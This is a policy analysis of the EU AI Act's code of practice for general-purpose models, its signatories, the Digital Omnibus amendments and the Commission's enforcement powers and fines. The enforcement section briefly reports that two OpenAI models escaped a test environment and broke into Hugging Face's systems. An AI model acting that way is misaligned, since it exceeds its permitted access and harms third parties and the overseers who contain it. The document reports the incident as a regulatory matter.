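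The authors also wanted to end the reporting of near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The final chapter narrowed the duty instead. A company mentions near misses to the Office mainly when they appear to be connected to an incident that did happen, but a near miss can also oblige the company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

The third draft required security of at least "SL3", a level defined by the American research institute RAND, and named two higher levels to aim for. The final chapter lets each company set its own security goal, but the goal must cover attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This is close to RAND's description of the attackers that SL3 should stop, so the minimum stayed about the same, but the final chapter dropped the explicit call for protection against the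 most capable states. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it, and this exemption will cover more models as open ones improve.

The remaining changes affect how outsiders and staff can check a company, and what it must do before release.

| Point | Earlier draft | Final safety chapter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
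| Performance indicators | Second draft: indicators for tracking individual measures | None | Weakened; compliance is harder to measure |
| Staff who report risks | Third draft: a separate promise not to retaliate | One example of a healthy risk culture | Weakened, though EU whistleblower law still applies |
| Publication | Second draft: companies encouraged to publish frameworks and reports, with redactions | Summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce risks | Weakened for the public; the AI Office still gets the full documents |
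| Smaller firms | Third draft: simpler compliance for small firms and start-ups where appropriate | Also covers firms just above the small-business limit; less detailed reports and possible help from the AI Office | Lighter reporting; the duties to evaluate and mitigate remain |
| Decision to release | Third draft: the risk assessment should "inform" the decision | The company may proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Clearer and firmer |

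### How much lobbying explains

The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The code shrank less than these numbers suggest, because the chairs merged many of the commitments. The industry paper had proposed such merging, and the chairs also adopted most of its proposals on early assessments and near misses. They did not adopt its proposals to make outside evaluation voluntary, shorten the list of risks, or remove the suggested qualifications for evaluators.

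The pattern suggests that companies influenced the paperwork more than the safety requirements, but it does not prove that this paper caused the changes. The chairs had received hundreds of submissions and had already announced in March that they would simplify the text. The paper also did not ask for weaker whistleblower protection or less publication, so the record contains no direct evidence that lobbying caused those two changes.

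Other industry groups complained more generally. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European associations considered the third draft encouraging but still too heavy on reporting. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, made the competitiveness argument openly. Its *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned of costly burdens, "especially for industrial use of AI", although a factory that uses somebody else's model has no duties under the code.

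Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, made the opposite complaint in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*. He warned that under the influence of large American technology firms, the code could merely legitimise what companies already did. The complaint has some merit. OpenAI, for example, had introduced a framework for serious risks in 2023. But a company can quietly abandon a practice it adopted voluntarily. Once it signs the code, it has to explain its decisions to a regulator, and drop or delay a model whose risks it cannot justify.

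In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the draft code. By then only the last round of drafting remained, and the final text kept the outside evaluations. US opposition may have strengthened the case for simplification, which European associations also wanted.

### Who signed, and with what reservations

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign if the national representatives on the EU's AI Board approved the code (OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*). Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also signed, although executives of both had asked the Commission in early July to delay the rules on models by two years.

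Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant. He sided with the European companies that wanted to pause the Act's implementation and predicted that the overreach would throttle frontier AI in Europe.

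Google signed despite its concerns. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote on 30 July that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". He was worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The safety chapter gives limited grounds for the last two worries, because signatories do not need approval before release and can remove sensitive commercial information from what they publish. But they must show the AI Office nearly everything, so a leak from the Office would be serious.

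Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers the frontier obligations, and refused the two chapters that apply to every model developer. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported the decision on the day xAI announced it. In its announcement, xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Of these three companies, only Meta rejected the code's rules on frontier safety.

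### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's claim can be tested against the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The deadlines for reporting incidents do not support it. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, which reduces legal uncertainty. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for incidents with high-risk systems.

His claim is much stronger on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to take part, and negotiators had left an external audit out of the December 2023 compromise. The code brings back a milder form of outside scrutiny. Several leading developers already use outside testers, but it stretches the wording of Article 55 to argue that state-of-the-art evaluation therefore includes them.

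The Model Report goes beyond what Articles 53 and 55 require. Article 53 obliges a provider to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, while a signatory must submit a detailed report by the time of release without being asked. However, Samwald and colleagues base this commitment partly on Article 56, which provides for regular reports to the AI Office from companies that join a code.

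The copyright chapter also adds detail to Article 53, which requires a policy for complying with copyright law. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must also name a contact for complaints and take technical steps to reduce infringing output. The Act does not list these steps, though a policy that led to none of them would arguably be inadequate.

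Meta was right that some measures exceed the text of the two articles. But "far beyond" is an exaggeration, since most of the safety chapter explains how to evaluate models, reduce risks and report incidents, all of which Article 55 already requires. A voluntary code can also include measures that the law does not require, because a company that objects can decline to sign.

Meta also had a fair point about legal uncertainty. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Many commitments also depend on what is "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises as other companies improve. But refusing to sign does not solve this problem, because Article 55 is vaguer than the code, and a company that relies on the Act alone has less guidance about what the AI Office will accept.

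### What refusal changes in law

Meta keeps the same duties but must demonstrate compliance "through other means", in the European Commission's words. It can still sign at any time. The Commission promises signatories more trust, less administrative work and greater legal certainty. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take into account commitments made in a code when it sets a fine.

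A company that has not signed the code has more freedom over its methods. It could, for instance, rely on its own staff for evaluations if it could show that their work was good enough. But the code still influences how the company is supervised. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code and explain the differences. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

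The consequences of refusing to sign depend on the AI Office. If the Office examines Meta's alternative measures closely, most companies will find it easier to sign. If it accepts vague assurances, a company can avoid the outside evaluators and the detailed reports with little difficulty, and signatories will question whether signing is worthwhile.

### The record up to December 2026

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, with xAI still signed up to the safety chapter only. Eight names had gone, including Lawise, Humane Technology and Cyber Institute, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gave no reason. None of the eight was a well-known developer of large models, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained, so the code's coverage of frontier developers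 hardly changed.

Meta had still not signed, and neither had the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models the Act also covers once they are on the EU market.

Meta and xAI have published their own safety frameworks. The first version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It did not treat loss of control or harmful manipulation as separate categories, so it covered only part of what the code requires. Meta published it before refusing to sign the code and did not write it in response to the Act. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control, which is closer to the chapter xAI signed. Outsiders cannot learn from either document what the company has sent to the AI Office.

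The release of Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 was the most visible test of Meta's position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta has not said whether it will publish the model's weights. She argues that this choice determines Meta's obligations under the Act, because Article 53 exempts open-source developers from some of the documentation requirements.

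But that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Muse Wonder is very probably one. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, so the company could hardly persuade the Commission that the model falls short of the frontier. If Meta offers Muse Wonder in the EU, it must meet Article 55 and all of Article 53, whether or not it publishes the weights. The extra time given to models released before August 2025 is unlikely to help, since Meta released the first Muse model only in April 2026.

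Meta's reluctance may have less to do with European law than Kaplan suggested. In June 2026, Meta was also the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the US government review its most capable models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those reviews are voluntary and separate from the AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all accepted some form of government testing.

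Of the signatories, OpenAI has published the fullest statement of how it says it follows the code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* is dated 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its power to fine model providers. It describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for identifying and managing serious risks, updated in 2025, and its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices correspond to legal requirements, including the code. OpenAI also says it brings outside experts into its testing and works with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models.

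This matches the code's main steps, but it is OpenAI's own account and is general. It omits how many Model Reports the company has submitted, what the AI Office thought of them, and whether OpenAI has reported any serious incidents. OpenAI also describes many of these practices as older than the code, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed its behaviour. Under the code, the public receives only summaries, so the AI Office is largely the only body that can check whether a signatory does what it promised.

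## The Digital Omnibus on AI, from proposal to law

Experts could soften the code of practice without a new law, but postponing the rules for high-risk systems required EU legislation. A draft of the Commission's plan leaked in early November 2025. According to press reports, it would have exempted some systems from registration and given companies a one-year grace period before authorities could fine them. On 19 November the Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law eight months later as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation gave vendors of high-risk systems such as the CV-ranking tool 16 more months to comply, but did not change model developers' duties under Articles 53 and 55.

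### A start date that depended on standards

The Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules once companies had the means to comply. According to the proposal's text on IPEX, the EU parliaments' information exchange, the Commission would first formally confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to AI in regulated products 12 months after it. If the Commission decided late or not at all, the rules would still apply to the first group from 2 December 2027 and to the second from 2 August 2028.

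DigitalEurope had reported in June 2025 that the full set of standards might not be ready before December 2026. If the Commission had taken its decision on 1 January 2027, the vendor of the CV tool would have had to comply from 1 July 2027, five months before the final date, and a maker of medical devices from 1 January 2028, seven months before the final date for products. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the vendor's deadline, because its six months to comply would have ended after the final date.

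This design addressed the complaint about missing standards, but it gave the Commission a lot of discretion. The proposal set no test for when measures were "adequate", and these measures could include the Commission's own guidelines as well as harmonised standards, so the Commission could have started the countdown with guidelines alone, before the standards were finished. The vendor would also have had only six months' notice, half of what DigitalEurope had asked for, and could not have known in advance when the six months would begin.

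### Why the legislators chose fixed dates

Parliament and the Council both rejected the mechanism, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), in which the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas traces each provision through the negotiations. They made the two backstop dates the start dates instead, which delays the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months and the rules for AI in products by 12 months.

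Fixed dates let companies and national authorities plan, and many of those authorities were late in setting up. Fixed dates also address a concern that civil society groups raised in July 2025, that companies helping to write the standards could gain time by working slowly. Under the Commission's mechanism, slow work could still have gained them a few months, which fixed dates prevent.

To get this certainty, the legislators accepted the longest delay the Commission had allowed for. Even if every standard is ready in early 2027, the rules will not start before December. The standards may also still be unfinished when the fixed dates arrive, as Poland warned in June 2025. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council urge the Commission to have standards and guidance in place "in due time", but the preamble is not binding. If the standards are late again, companies can use the same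 argument for another postponement.

The delay will also exempt some systems for good. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The new law clarifies that selling a single unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the vendor first sells its CV tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it can keep selling the tool in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, and the employers who use it are exempt too. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

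The original Act contained the same exemption with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, so the postponement extends it to another 16 months of new Annex III systems. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a vendor that replaces the language model inside its tool would have trouble arguing that the design is the same.

### Machinery and other regulated products

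The hardest dispute concerned products already subject to EU safety laws. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices and toys, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, in addition to the product law. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write equivalent requirements into the product laws over time. Manufacturers prefer Section B because they then deal with one law and usually one authority.

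Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council had already favoured a sectoral approach for machinery in its March 2026 negotiating mandate. Negotiators from the two institutions and the European Commission were expected to finish in late April, but they still disagreed about the annex. The deal they reached on 7 May moved only machinery. DigitalEurope had asked for medical devices to move as well.

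Parliament did not consistently defend strict rules on the Omnibus, despite its reputation for doing so. It was stricter than the Council on marking AI-generated content, and it saved the AI literacy duty that the Commission wanted to drop. But it wanted to limit the Act's direct application to products much more than the final law does.

A company that builds an industrial robot with an AI safety system will therefore find its obligations in the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to that law through delegated acts, which have to apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a consistent level of protection. On paper, the robot maker faces the same requirements on the same date under a different law, but the AI Act no longer applies directly as a fallback. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to its text, machinery could for a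 time have no equivalent of the high-risk rules.

Makers of other products got smaller concessions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which a product law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, and limit the Act's requirement in those cases. A medical device company, for example, already has to run a risk management process, so the Commission could exempt it from some of the AI Act's risk management requirements. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection, so the benefit to companies depends on how much duplication the Commission finds.

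The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software used solely for convenience, performance, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts. A system that schedules a machine's maintenance to save electricity should therefore fall outside the definition. But any system whose failure would endanger people's health and safety still counts, whatever its purpose, which limits the effect of the change.

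Another amendment addresses the shortage of organisations that can certify products. Testing organisations already approved under a product law may assess AI in those products before getting separate approval under the AI Act, provided they meet certain conditions and apply for that approval by 28 January 2028. This eases, at least temporarily, the bottleneck that DigitalEurope described for medical devices.

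After the deal, formal adoption was quick. On 16 June the European Parliament adopted the agreed text in place of the amendments it had voted for on 26 March, and the Council followed on 29 June. The law was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

### The main provisions compared

| Provision | Original Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
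| High-risk systems under Annex III | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after a Commission decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | AI Act applies directly | No change | Requirements move to the machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
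| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Extra time until 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for those systems |
| AI literacy | Companies must ensure that staff have a sufficient level | Commission and governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| Systems in a sensitive area that the provider considers not high-risk | Registration in the EU database | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
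| Smaller firms | Simpler documentation for small and medium-sized firms; simpler quality system for those with fewer than ten employees | Simpler documentation also for firms just above the limit; simpler quality system for all small and medium-sized firms | As proposed, but the simpler quality system is only for firms without partner or linked companies |
| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Extended to other providers and deployers, if necessary | Same extension, but only if strictly necessary |
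| National sandboxes | By 2 August 2026 | Same deadline | By 2 August 2027 |
| EU-level sandbox | None | Optional, run by the AI Office | Optional, run by the AI Office |
| AI that generates sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office has supervisory powers | AI Office alone is responsible, with powers to follow in a later act | AI Office alone is responsible, with some exceptions and with powers set out in the law |

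The Omnibus will save companies less than the Commission estimated, because Parliament kept a form of their duty to train staff in AI literacy. Ending that duty accounted for more than half of even the upper figure in the Commission's estimate of €297 million to €433 million a year. If companies save nothing on training, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two estimates, because companies that no longer have to reach a particular level of training can do less.

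Registration involved little money, but it mattered to people outside the companies. The Act lets a provider decide that a system used in a sensitive area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The public database is the main way to find out who has claimed this exemption. The Commission wanted to end registration and have providers keep their reasoning on file. The final law keeps the database entry but drops the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where it sells the system. A journalist will be able to see that a company has exempted its recruitment software, and on which ground, but not why the company thinks the ground applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

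The 20-person vendor of the CV tool can now use the simplified quality system, which affects the largest item on its compliance bill. Its savings depend on guidelines the law requires the Commission to write. The Commission had proposed this relief for all small and medium-sized firms, but the legislators restricted it to firms without partner or linked companies, which stops a large group from using it through a small subsidiary.

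Firms just above the small-business limit also get lower maximum fines, except when they use AI in a way the Act bans. The Commission's proposal did not include this exception.

The omnibus lets more companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. To find out whether its tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, a company needs to know which applicants belong to one, but the GDPR generally forbids it to process such information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new exception also covers employers that use such systems, and companies that develop other systems or models. They must first establish that artificial or anonymised data would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's proposal had dropped the word "strictly" before "necessary",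 and Parliament and the Council restored it.

The Commission and the Council wanted to give existing systems until February 2027 to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content, while Parliament wanted to give them only until November 2026. The legislators agreed on 2 December 2026. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

Sandboxes for supervised testing were one of Draghi's main requests, and the legislators gave national governments another year to set them up, rather than the 16 months the Council had wanted. The law was meant to help innovators, but this delay postpones a benefit for them along with the burdens. A separate amendment partly makes up for the delay by letting makers of products under Section A, such as medical devices, test high-risk AI in real conditions outside a sandbox. For products under Section B, such as cars, governments may permit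 such tests under national rules.

### The new ban

Although the Omnibus was meant to reduce burdens, the legislators also added a prohibition that the Commission had not proposed. It targets "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a sexual image. The Council and Parliament both included it in their positions of March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

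The ban covers realistic pictures, video, sound or similar material depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly artificial material, with an exception for lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

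A company that sells a system made for this purpose breaks the law whatever precautions it takes. The provider of an image generator built for general use breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. If a user finds a phrasing that gets past a chatbot's filter, that single failure would not put the provider in breach, but ignoring reports that the phrasing works would, because the safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

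A user breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make such material, so someone who gets a sexual image by accident does not break it.

This rule applies equally to all systems, whether a frontier developer's chatbot or a small app. Several leading developers sell products that generate images, so the Omnibus increased their obligations in this respect.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

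Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) contains the rules on general-purpose models. An article-by-article comparison of the final regulation with the original text shows one amendment to that chapter.

| Article | Subject | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Classification of models with systemic risk; threshold of 10^25 operations | None |
| 52 | Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification | None |
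| 53 | Duties of all providers of general-purpose models | None |
| 54 | EU representatives of foreign providers | None |
| 55 | Frontier obligations | None |
| 56 | Codes of practice | Paragraph 6 only |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the Act that shows the additions and deletions, gives the same result.

The new Article 56(6) removes a power and changes who judges a code. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, used to assess together whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Now the Commission makes the assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Companies will notice little difference because the AI Office is part of the Commission, but the member states now advise on the assessment instead of jointly making it.

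The Commission also lost its power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Act did not explain this phrase, which may have meant only that companies everywhere in the EU could rely on an approved code. It could also have let the Commission extend the code to companies that had not signed it, such as Meta. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council take the first view, arguing that formal approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. If the second reading was right, the amendment removed a way for the Commission to put pressure on companies that refuse to sign, though the Commission had never used it.

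The Commission keeps a related power under Article 56(9) to write common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. These rules would apply to every provider. The Commission endorsed the code in 2025, so it could use this power only if the AI Office later found it inadequate.

The Commission wrote in the preamble to its proposal that it would delete the approval power, but the operative text replaced only the first part of Article 56(6) and left in place the sentence granting the power. The legislators corrected this. However, Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one is gone. The legislators tried to address this in the new preamble, which states that providers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The preamble cites Article 54(2), which is about representatives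 of foreign companies, where it almost certainly means Article 55(2). A court would probably recognise what the legislators intended, but a company in a dispute over the code could base an argument on the wording.

Provisions elsewhere in the Act that support the model rules also stayed the same. Article 113 and the transition period for older models keep their original dates, and the Commission can still fine model providers and examine their models, including the source code. The executives who had asked for a two-year pause in the model rules therefore did not get one, and DigitalEurope did not get a permanent exemption for older models or an end to the Commission's access to source code.

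Two amendments outside Chapter V do mention AI models. One permits the use of sensitive data to detect bias, which creates no duty. The other adds to the obligations of model developers. Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. The new text explicitly names AI models and allows authorities to fine companies that do not comply. If the CV tool runs on another company's language model, the vendor will be entitled to such an agreement once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

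The Commission had not proposed this. It helps European firms that build on models they cannot inspect.

### One supervisor for a company's model and its products

The most important change for frontier developers is that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI developed both the chatbot and its underlying models. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, even if another company developed the model.

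| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A model developer's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A CV-ranking tool that a model developer sells on top of its own model | AI Office |
| A CV-ranking tool that a small vendor builds on another company's model | National authority |
| An AI assistant inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| An employer's use of any of these CV-ranking tools | National authority |

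National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Under the original Act, the AI Office could already supervise systems that providers built on their own models, but it was not the sole authority responsible for them. The Commission proposed giving the Office exclusive responsibility and defining its enforcement powers later, in an implementing act. Parliament and the Council instead wrote those powers into the law, in four new articles. The Office can demand information, enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also order access to a system and require the company to preserve data. If it suspects a breach, it can open an investigation and either accept binding commitments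 from the company or find a breach and impose a fine.

A company that refuses to cooperate can also face penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The maximum is about €2.7 million a day for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. Companies gained safeguards in return, including the right to see much of the AI Office's file and to see its preliminary findings before it decides. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine.

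These powers concern systems. The AI Office's powers over the models themselves, including the frontier obligations, come from other articles that the Omnibus did not change. But if a chatbot helps a user plan a cyberattack, the cause may lie in the model, the filters around it, or both. One authority can now examine the whole product, which the Commission gave as a reason for the change.

This concentration also has a drawback, since the system depends on the AI Office's staff and its willingness to act against large companies. If the Office does nothing about a developer's chatbot, a national authority cannot step in. It can only send the Office a reasoned request, which the Office must answer within four months. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, of whom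 15 could come from elsewhere in the Commission. The legislators added that the Office must have "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular number of staff.

Until December 2027, the AI Office will have few rules to enforce on AI systems, mainly the bans, the transparency duties and the weakened AI literacy duty.

### Too much or too little

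Rights groups saw the Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed without an impact assessment, as a rollback of protections. Raposo, writing in September 2026, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the changes were cosmetic.

The European Commission called its amendments technical and answered that they did not change the protection of rights, because they would not affect "the scope of the regulated AI systems" or the substantive requirements for those systems. It also cited its consultations.

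The consultations were less thorough than the number of responses suggests. The first round drew 718 responses, but its consultations covered AI strategy, cybersecurity and data policy, each with a section on simplification. The call for evidence on the digital package ran for four weeks and drew 513 responses. It closed on 14 October 2025, and the Commission published its proposal 36 days later. The panel for small and medium-sized firms drew 106 responses.

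The claim about scope was mostly accurate for the proposal but does not hold for the final law. Parliament and the Council moved machinery to another law, narrowed the definition of a safety component and broadened the ban on harmful practices. The Commission's staff document came before these changes, so it could not have covered them. Rights groups therefore had a stronger case that evidence was lacking in July 2026 than in November 2025, although one of the additions was a ban that protects the people they represent.

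Their argument about the delay is also sound. Someone rejected by a CV-screening tool in early 2027 can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, but the vendor won't yet have to examine the tool for bias, and the employer won't have to disclose using it. Under the original timetable, both duties would have applied by then, at least for new tools. Without technical standards to follow, vendors might have complied badly or at great expense. That supports some delay, but it doesn't explain why older products should remain exempt unless their design changes.

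Raposo's description fits the content of the high-risk rules. From December 2027 the vendor of the CV tool will have to do nearly everything the original Act required, including managing risks, checking data and putting the tool through a conformity assessment, though with a shorter form and a simpler quality system. Companies that objected to the requirements themselves, and not just to the date, gained little.

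The Commission had already answered this kind of criticism in its proposal. It set out to make "targeted" changes so that companies could apply the Act smoothly, and did not promise to rewrite it. Much of the relief was to come from guidelines on matters such as which systems are high-risk and how the Act fits with data protection law. That is a fair defence of the Omnibus on its own terms, but it also means the Commission never tested the larger claim of Draghi and the executives that the requirements are too heavy even for a company that has standards to follow.

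The two criticisms are compatible if timing and content are considered separately. The Omnibus changed the start dates of the high-risk rules far more than their requirements. It changed neither the timing nor the content of the frontier obligations, so neither criticism applies to them.

### The other simplification projects

The Commission proposed a separate omnibus on data law on the same day, 19 November 2025. It would amend the GDPR and other laws and make it easier for companies to justify training AI on personal data. Frontier developers have more to gain from that change than from anything in the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council passed the AI omnibus separately because of the August 2026 deadline, and none of the proposed changes to the GDPR are in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

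The Commission also opened a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and their combined cost to companies. The review does not itself amend any law, but it is the most likely place for another attempt to change the substance of the AI Act.

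## Enforcement of the frontier rules since August 2026

The frontier obligations applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience as a lawyer for model providers and calls the AI Office's approach during that year very cooperative. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from providers, examine their models and fine them.

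The Commission already had a difficult case when it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. By December, the Commission had put many questions to OpenAI and other developers, but it had not announced a formal proceeding or a fine against any model provider.

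### The Commission's powers

The AI Office does the day-to-day work of enforcement on the Commission's behalf.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Produces only what the provider knows and discloses |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation |
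| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance or safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to investigate before it opens formal proceedings. It opens proceedings when it is considering a fine.

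Under the procedure that the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, it can demand a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, depending on what evaluators are testing. This includes everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, because otherwise the company could find out which behaviour they were testing and correct only that. DigitalEurope had asked the EU in 2025 to end the Commission's access to source code, but the procedure confirmed that access and added much more.

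The Commission's power to order improvements is less complete. *Article 93* lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 but does not mention Article 55, which sets out the safety duties. The Commission can fine a company that neglects those duties, but to make it add safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It does not formally need an evaluation to have the model restricted or withdrawn, but a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. Before the Commission requests any measures, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the company offers.

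The Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the provider appears to have broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Developers still do not need approval to release a model, but the Commission could stop a release it knew about in time.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file, although as a rule only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted documents. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

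### The size of a fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* text bases the maximum on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of (3% × turnover) and €15 million

A large provider with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million, which is 3% of its turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, 3% is only €300,000, so the maximum is instead €15 million, or one and a half times its annual sales. The €15 million maximum applies to every provider with a turnover below €500 million, the level at which 3% equals €15 million.

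Article 101 has no lower maximum for small firms, so on paper the formula is much harsher for a start-up than for Google. But the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine that bankrupted a small company over a late document.

For the large provider, the maximum fine is far higher than the likely cost of compliance. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that complying would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations. At that cost, skipping the work would save money on average only if the chance of a €600 million fine were below about 0.2%. If compliance cost ten times as much, the threshold would still be only about 2%.

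The fine deters a company less when avoiding it means holding back a valuable model. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion sells about €1.7 billion a month, nearly three times the maximum fine. If it feared losing that much business to a competitor by waiting, it might release the model and pay the fine. The power to take a model off the market is then the more serious threat, because the company would lose the sales it had hoped to gain.

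Turnover in the preceding year also understates the size of a fast-growing company. If the large provider triples its turnover to €60 billion the following year, a maximum fine based on the earlier figure is only 1% of its current turnover.

### Staff and outside experts

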